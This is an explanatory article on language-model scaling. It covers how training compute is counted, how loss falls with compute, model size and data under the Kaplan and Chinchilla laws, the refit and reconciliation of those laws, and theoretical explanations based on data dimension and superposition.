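# Training compute and AI capability: what a ten-fold increase buys, and whether new abilities emerge with scale

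## What training compute is and how a model's progress is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They run text through it and adjust the numbers in small steps until the predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The companies that build the most advanced models have increased it steeply because they expect a bigger training run to give a better model. According to figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Whether the companies are right depends on what "better" means,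 and researchers measure that in two different ways, by how well a model predicts text and by how well it does on tasks that people care about.

### Tokens, parameters and the cost of a training run

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

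Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Further training teaches it to do that. Much of this further training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

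The cost of pretraining follows from simple counting. To process one token, the model in effect multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and engineers call this step the forward pass. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that really came next and works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, because it needs two sets of gradients, or rates of change of the error: one with respect to the parameters and one with respect to the inputs of each layer, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) sets out. Two operations forward and four back make six per parameter for every token:

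C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to complete that many.

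The rule is approximate because it ignores most of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put the omitted computation at typically less than a tenth of the total for the models they analysed. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters used for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the open model Trinity Large at 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. With 17 trillion training tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would overstate the figure thirty-fold.

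A compute total doesn't show how a developer divided it between model size and training text. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model in the same list, is listed at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. It has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 120 times as many tokens. "Ten times the compute" can therefore mean a model ten times larger, ten times as much text, or a smaller increase in both.

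Reinforcement learning requires extra computation because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. For one common RL method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to write each token and six to learn from it. That makes eight in total, or ten if a reference copy of the model also has to evaluate the token.

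### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

A model's loss is the standard measure of how well it predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that point is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p, and the model's overall loss is the average of these values over a long stretch of text that the developers kept out of the training data.

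If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51, and it would be zero if the model were certain and correct. Because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes raise it sharply. A model that gives the right token 0.5 two times in a row has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives it 0.9 and then 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, even though the mean probability is the same. No model can reach zero loss over a whole body of text, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call the loss that remains for this reason the irreducible loss.

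Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the example, perplexity falls from 2 to about 1.67. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The two measures carry the same information, and "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

Frontier AI developers still use loss routinely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common measure, and published OpenAI's own measurements as a start. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes these measurements, which cover the base models of 13 systems since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed dataset drawn from OpenAI's own code. Keeping the dataset fixed matters because loss depends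 on how predictable the text is and how it is split into tokens. A loss of 0.9 on one company's code is therefore not equivalent to a loss of 0.9 on another's.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly or the share of its programs that run as they should. The GPT-3 paper reports both accuracy and perplexity for LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, where the right word is hard to guess without the preceding paragraph. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 76.2% of the words right, at a perplexity of 3.00, which corresponds to a typical probability of one third for the right word. The accuracy can be much higher than that because an answer is correct whenever the model gives the right word a higher probability than any other word, even if that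 probability is well below one half.

So the loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example, where the probability of the right token rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss fell by about a quarter. Accuracy might not have changed, because the right token could already have been the model's first choice. A benchmark score also depends on how the tester asks the question. When Brown and colleagues put a few worked examples before each LAMBADA passage, the same GPT-3, with the same parameters, scored 86.4%.

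Further training widens the gap. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). During that later stage, a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two products built on equally good base models can therefore have very different abilities. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found that among models with public parameters and the same base-model perplexity, newer ones tended to score higher on an index that combines many benchmarks.

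### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Much of the research on scaling consists of fitting a curve, usually a power law, to results from models of different sizes. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and training time did not limit performance, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The factor is the same whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Ten doublings make the model about a thousand times larger and reduce the loss to roughly 0.6 of its original value.

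A power law has the form y = a × x⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b × log x, which is a straight line with slope −b. Papers on scaling therefore draw their charts on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity, usually by ten, so that readers can check a power law by eye and extend it with a ruler. Logarithmic axes also fit very different amounts of compute on one chart. On an ordinary axis with GPT-2's training compute one centimetre from the origin, GPT-3's would be 75 centimetres away and GPT-4's fifty metres away.

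Such a chart can hide how fast the required compute grows, because a straight line looks like steady progress from steady increases in compute. Ord's essay illustrates this with the best-known chart from the 2020 paper, where the line is straight but halving the test loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

Benchmark charts often put only the horizontal axis, compute, on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns about these charts in particular. On an invented benchmark where every ten-fold increase in compute adds ten points, going from 30% to 40% might take a developer from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, an extra 9 × 10²¹. Going from 50% to 60% would then take an extra 9 × 10²³, a hundred times as much for the same ten points. A score also cannot pass 100%, so over a wide enough range of compute the straight line flattens into an S-shaped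 curve.

Scaling can still be worth the money. Ord allows that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its scores, in which case a developer could rationally pay a steeply rising price for small measured gains. But because of how the axes are scaled, the same line can show both that performance improves steadily with compute and that each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last.

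### Three claims, and three meanings of "reliably"

The belief that ten times the compute produces a better model combines three claims. The first is that loss falls predictably as training compute grows. The second is that as the loss falls, models get better at tasks people want done. The third is that some abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the third claim its usual form, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

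Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A model's loss might fall only because the model has become better at predicting the quirks of a particular collection of web pages, which would be of little use. Brown and colleagues raised this concern about their own results and had to address it with task scores, because a loss curve could not rule it out. A smooth loss curve also does not show that abilities improve smoothly. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, while on other tasks they improved throughout.

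The claim that more compute "reliably" improves models is also ambiguous. It may mean that compute helps in every case, that it helps on average, or that it helps by an amount known in advance. The GPT-3 results supported these three claims to different degrees. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest. The loss was largely predictable, following the power law from earlier work across a further hundred-fold range of compute with only slight deviations. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks also rose with model size, although Brown and colleagues caution against treating that average as a rigorous measure. For individual tasks, they claimed only that gains were relatively smooth on "most tasks". Even the largest model still struggled with some, including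 a test of whether one statement follows from another and two sets of reading-comprehension questions.

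## How loss falls as training compute grows

The claim that loss falls predictably has the longest experimental record of the three, starting with experiments that varied the amount of training data rather than compute. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested six neural network designs from machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut training sets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and looked for the model size that worked best with each. In all four fields, the error on unseen data fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

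Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, and language models had the smallest. The exponent was 0.066 for models that predict whole words, so ten times as much text lowered their loss by only 14%.

Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. As the data grew, two kinds of language model with quite different internal structures improved at almost exactly the same rate. The Baidu team expected the power law to hold only in the middle of a longer curve. With very little data a model can do no better than guess, and with enough data the only errors left are those no model could avoid. None of the real applications in the study had reached that point.

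### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues extended this work in 2020 to model size and compute. They used transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models since. Their models ranged in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was much clearer without them.

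A model can predict badly because it is too small, has seen too little text or stopped training too soon. To measure the effect of one of these limits, the researchers had to keep the others from affecting the result. For model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they trained one large model on subsets of different sizes and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving. For compute, they compared models of many sizes at each budget and kept the one with the lowest loss. In all three cases, the loss fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

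| What grows | Range covered | Exponent | Loss after a ten-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about a million-fold | 0.076 | 84% of its previous value |
| Training tokens | more than a hundred-fold | 0.095 | 80% of its previous value |
| Training compute | about a hundred-million-fold | 0.050 | 89% of its previous value |

Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute is divided between a larger model and more training, so a ten-fold increase in compute does not increase either one ten-fold. The figure of 0.050 is adjusted for batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Most of the runs used a single batch size, so the researchers estimated how much compute the same results would have needed with smaller, more efficient batches. Without that adjustment the exponent was 0.057, but they recommended the adjusted trend for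 making predictions.

The trend depended little on the network's shape or the choice of test text. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth forty-fold, with the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent. On books, Wikipedia and other text, their models' loss was somewhat higher but fell with model size at nearly the same rate. This partly answers the concern Brown and colleagues raised about GPT-3, that a falling loss might reflect only the quirks of one collection of web pages.

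### What ten times the compute does to the loss

With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89. A second ten-fold increase brings it to 0.79 of its starting value and a third to 0.71. The fitted formula also gives the loss itself:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

Here C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine performing a million billion operations per second gets through in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Starting from one such day, the formula gives these values:

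| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Share of starting loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.66 | 1.00 | 14.3 |
| 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 8.6 × 10²¹ | 2.11 | 0.79 | 8.3 |
| 8.6 × 10²² | 1.88 | 0.71 | 6.6 |

The first ten-fold increase in compute raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from about 7.0% to 9.4%. Each ten-fold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, first by 0.29, then by 0.26, then by 0.23.

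Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is the million-fold increase in Ord's example, or about six ten-fold increases. This figure is very sensitive to the exponent: with the unadjusted 0.057, halving the loss would take only about 190,000 times the compute. The exponent makes little difference for a single ten-fold increase, which reduces the loss to 0.88 of its value instead of 0.89.

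Halving the loss may not be possible. The formula predicts that loss would approach zero with unlimited compute, but text is partly unpredictable, so the real loss cannot fall that far. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their equations conflict long before the predicted loss nears zero. Their recipe for efficient training increased the amount of text only slowly as compute grew, and their data law sets a minimum loss for a given amount of text. Beyond around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute law predicts a loss below that minimum. The two laws meet at a loss of about 1.7, which the researchers suggested might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. They considered these numbers highly uncertain, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study overturned the recipe in 2022. Still, halving the starting loss in the table would bring it to 1.33, well below the point where the 2020 laws stop being consistent.

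### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

A formula with a separate term for the irreducible loss avoids the absurdity of a loss that approaches zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that used one:

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows, while the constant c stays the same. Over a short range, the curve looks much like a plain power law. Suppose c is 1.7, the reducible loss starts at 1.0, and each ten-fold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.68. The total loss then falls from 2.70 to 2.38, then to 2.16 and 2.01. The first ten-fold increase lowers the total loss by 12%, about as much as in the 2020 formula, but the third lowers it by only 7%.

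OpenAI wanted a forecast because it is impractical to tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error. The company worked on training methods meant to behave the same way at every scale. It used them to train a series of smaller models, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a, b and c to their results. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

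The company reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and illustrates this with a chart, but it does not state the size of the error. The size matters because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. With the 2020 exponent, a model would need about 1.8 times as much compute to lower its loss by 3%, so a forecast could look almost perfect on a chart and still be off by the equivalent of a large amount of compute.

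Even so, this is better evidence than a curve fitted to existing results, because OpenAI made the prediction before it knew the answer. The trend held across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and a developer could estimate the loss of an extremely expensive run from runs that each cost a tiny fraction as much. But this is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, and it covers only one series of models and one kind of text.

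It also depended on every model in the series being well trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings were easier to find for larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A scaling law thus describes what well-tuned models achieve, and a developer who tunes the small models badly may fit the wrong curve. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small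 models, even carefully tuned ones.

Researchers can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. OpenAI made separate predictions for a set of programming problems and wrote that some other capabilities remained hard to predict. A successful forecast also does not explain why the curve has this shape, which makes it difficult to know how far the trend will continue. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and several researchers have since tried to develop one.

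### Explaining the curve from the dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the power law from the geometry of the data. The dimension of the data is the number of independent ways it can vary. Photographs of a vase on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle of the vase changes, they vary in one dimension. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network reduces its inputs to the d dimensions that matter for its predictions.

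The best prediction then varies smoothly from point to point in a d-dimensional space. The network approximates it by dividing the space into small regions and using a simple rule in each, like covering a hilly landscape with flat tiles. Halving the width of the regions takes 2 times as many of them on a line, 4 times as many on a flat surface, 8 times as many in a solid block, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. If the number of regions is roughly the number of parameters N, the width s of each region shrinks as N^(−1/d).

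The remaining step concerns the error inside each region. A smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, so the prediction is off by an amount proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of that error and is therefore proportional to s⁴. Substituting N^(−1/d) for s gives

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

which is a power law with exponent 4/d. If the data has 8 dimensions, ten times the parameters cut the reducible loss by about two thirds. If it has 53, they cut it by only 16%.

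In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the amount of data. As the number of training examples, D, grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss again follows a power law whose exponent depends on d. The loss behaves differently when either the model or the dataset is already far larger than the other requires. Enlarging it further then brings the loss towards a fixed limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples or the width of the network, whatever the data. Their experiments matched this closely, but they regard the regime that depends on d as closer to how developers train real networks.

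The cleanest evidence for the theory comes from artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks whose outputs depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate them. They measured the exponent from the students' losses and, separately, the dimension from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal representations. The dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted this relation quite well, although Bahri and colleagues found it less clear for other networks on standard image datasets. They also found that adding noise to the images changed the exponent a great deal, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. Both results are expected if the exponent depends on the structure of the inputs.

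The fit is much worse for language. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. They had hoped for a match and could not explain the gap, though it does not refute the theory, which gives only a minimum for the exponent. Their method of measuring dimension is also less reliable above about 20 dimensions, far fewer than language seems to need.

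If the theory is right, it explains why the trend has lasted so long. With 53 dimensions, halving the width of every region would take 2⁵³, or about nine million billion, times as many parameters. Even a huge increase in model size therefore changes the resolution only slightly, so the power law should hold across a wide range of sizes. It would end when the model ran short of data or its loss approached the irreducible level. Sharma and Kaplan also say the data might have extra, very thin dimensions that only enormous models could resolve. The loss would then keep falling, but more slowly.

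### Explaining the curve from the packing of features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the cause inside the model instead. A language model represents each feature, such as a token or a concept, as a direction in an internal space. The number of dimensions in this space, called the model's width, is typically a few thousand at most, while the vocabulary alone can contain more than fifty thousand tokens. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more than m features has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

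Overlap causes errors because an active feature adds a small false signal to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The overlap between two directions ranges from 0, when they are at a right angle, to 1, when they are the same. If a model of width m has many more than m directions, spread out as evenly as possible, the typical overlap is about 1/√m. The error grows with the square of the false signal, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore halves the error, because the squared overlap falls from about 0.001 to about 0.0005.

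To test this, Liu and colleagues built a small artificial model that compresses 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions (m) and then tries to recover them. One training setting let them control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the model kept the most common features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Theories in which models learn many separate skills, the most common first, resemble this case. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for three very different frequency patterns. The exponent changed only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

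They then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Excluding the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

This matches language better than the data-dimension theory has, but it does not prove that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues measured overlap in existing language models but did not alter it to see whether the loss would change. Their artificial model has none of the layers that a real model uses to combine features, and they explain its behaviour with approximate arguments rather than a full mathematical solution. An earlier theory also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, for a different reason.

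*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a follow-up by Yizhou Liu, adds the effects of depth and training time. In this account, a model's layers mostly average out one another's errors, so one part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth. Another part is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because the function that turns the model's outputs into probabilities slows learning as the predictions improve. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of the width m, so a loss proportional to 1/m is also proportional to N^(−1/3). The data term is proportional to D^(−1/3). When a developer divides extra compute evenly between parameters and data, each grows as the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Each ten-fold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible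 loss by 0.68, the same rate as in the worked example for GPT-4's formula.

Liu fitted the combined formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla results and found exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 for data, near the predicted 1, 1 and 1/3. Adding the three terms together is partly a guess. The Chinchilla results also fit the data-dimension theory poorly. Their exponent for parameters, after allowing for irreducible loss, is about 0.34, which would imply only 12 dimensions, even further from the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured. But superposition does not explain the large differences that Hestness and colleagues found between the exponents for speech, images and text, differences that can easily be explained by a theory based on the data.

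Superposition does not imply an early end to the trend either. The interference would disappear only if a model's width roughly matched the number of features it needs, and Liu sees no sign that current models are close to this. But Liu and colleagues argue that widening models is becoming an inefficient way to improve them. Doubling the width at a given depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters. They also note that the largest open models have grown mainly by adding layers, so their theory may describe those models less well. Liu expects better scaling to come from new network designs, and on the most optimistic estimate the compute exponent could rise from 1/6 to 1/2. Ten times the compute would then remove 68% of the reducible loss instead of 32%. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues looked for a design that would make the curve steeper but did not find one.

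## How to split compute between model size and data, and how far the fitted laws can be trusted

The compute law of 2020 assumes that developers split every budget optimally between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for text. Ten times the compute should then go into a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

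Other developers followed this advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the advice was wrong and that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them.

### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal split, the one that reaches the lowest loss for a given budget, in three ways:

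- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses at each budget form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
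- They fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

The best model size grew as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third. In other words, model size and text should grow at about the same rate. The valley method gave similar answers on two other collections of text, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code. The two recipes drift apart quickly as compute grows:

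| Increase in compute | Model size, 2020 recipe | Text, 2020 recipe | Model size and text, Chinchilla recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and called it Chinchilla. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

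Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was also lower, at 7.16 against 7.75, although the researchers warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages.

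Some of Chinchilla's advantage may have come from other changes. It used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which the researchers found lowers the loss by itself, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. The researchers made only one comparison at that scale, but in a smaller one, at 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new recipe also beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by the old one.

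### The formula and its refit

The formula from the third method has been more widely used than the other two results, because it gives a loss for any combination of model size and text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

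At Chinchilla's scale, these values imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI investigated this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The original data were not public, so they recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

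The original fit went wrong in two ways. The DeepMind researchers rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. More seriously, they averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. They later confirmed this second mistake, which also explains their improbably precise estimate of the exponent for model size, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

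The refit relies on points read from a chart, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and leaves out five runs with very little training text for the model's size. But it removes the disagreement between the three methods, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### What ten times the compute buys at Chinchilla's scale

The formula also shows how fast the loss falls when a developer splits compute well. Suppose the budget stays fixed and the developer makes the model 1% larger. Since C ≈ 6ND, the text must shrink by about 1%. The size term then falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about b per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

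a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio to each other, so they must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as Cᵖ, then D grows as C^(1−p). The size term shrinks as C^(−ap) and the data term as C^(−b(1−p)). Setting the exponents equal gives p = b/(a + b), and so

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the DeepMind values, the exponent is about 0.155, so ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. With the refitted values, the exponent is 0.178 and the reduction is 34%. The exponent of 1/6 that Liu derived from superposition lies between the two.

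The effect on the total loss is much smaller. Take Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and multiply both by 3.16:

| | Published formula | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total loss after ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Reduction in reducible loss | 29% | 34% |
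| Reduction in total loss | 3.7% | 2.7% |

The 2020 formula predicted that every ten-fold increase in compute would reduce loss by 11%, at any scale. The refitted formula predicts nearly the same reduction, 10%, at 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the models are small and much of their loss is still reducible. At Chinchilla's scale, about 6,800 times that budget, most of the remaining loss is irreducible and the predicted reduction is below 3%.

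A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, only 1.3% above Chinchilla's, but a well-split run could have reached that loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute. The size of the remaining gains is also uncertain, because the table's two estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.13, about twice as much as a ten-fold increase in compute would remove.

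### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the conflict with the 2020 study to its learning-rate schedule. Training programs usually make large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones later, which is called learning-rate decay. The 2020 study used one long schedule for every run, so a loss recorded partway through was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. They thought this made training on less text look worse than it was and eventually biased the results towards larger models.

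Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding the 2020 experiment and changing one thing at a time. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and over 900 training runs. On a collection of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent | Growth in model size for ten times the compute |
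|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

The copy starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then lowered it with a correction for batch size.

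The largest single change came from counting the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out. This omitted about 10% of the computation in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so the best model size appeared to start much lower and grow faster with compute than it did.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the adjustments to the model's weights grow from near zero to full size. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. The smallest models needed less text than that in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient just to finish warmup. The fixed batch size also hurt small models, because at low budgets they got only a few hundred updates.

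The experiments did not support DeepMind's explanation. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run barely changed the exponent, and the final set-up reproduced the Chinchilla result with no decay. The model size it predicted as best for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a related explanation, attributing the 2020 result to extrapolation from early training, before the models had converged.

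Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely with algebra. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula to exclude embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in 2020, and used it to generate artificial results for models of the sizes Kaplan studied. A power law fitted to these results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the Chinchilla formula implies about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

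The same exercise also accounts for the 2020 law for loss. Pearce and Song fitted a power law with no irreducible term to their artificial results and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the measured 0.057. A curve that levels off looks nearly straight over a short range, so a power law without that term can still fit it closely.

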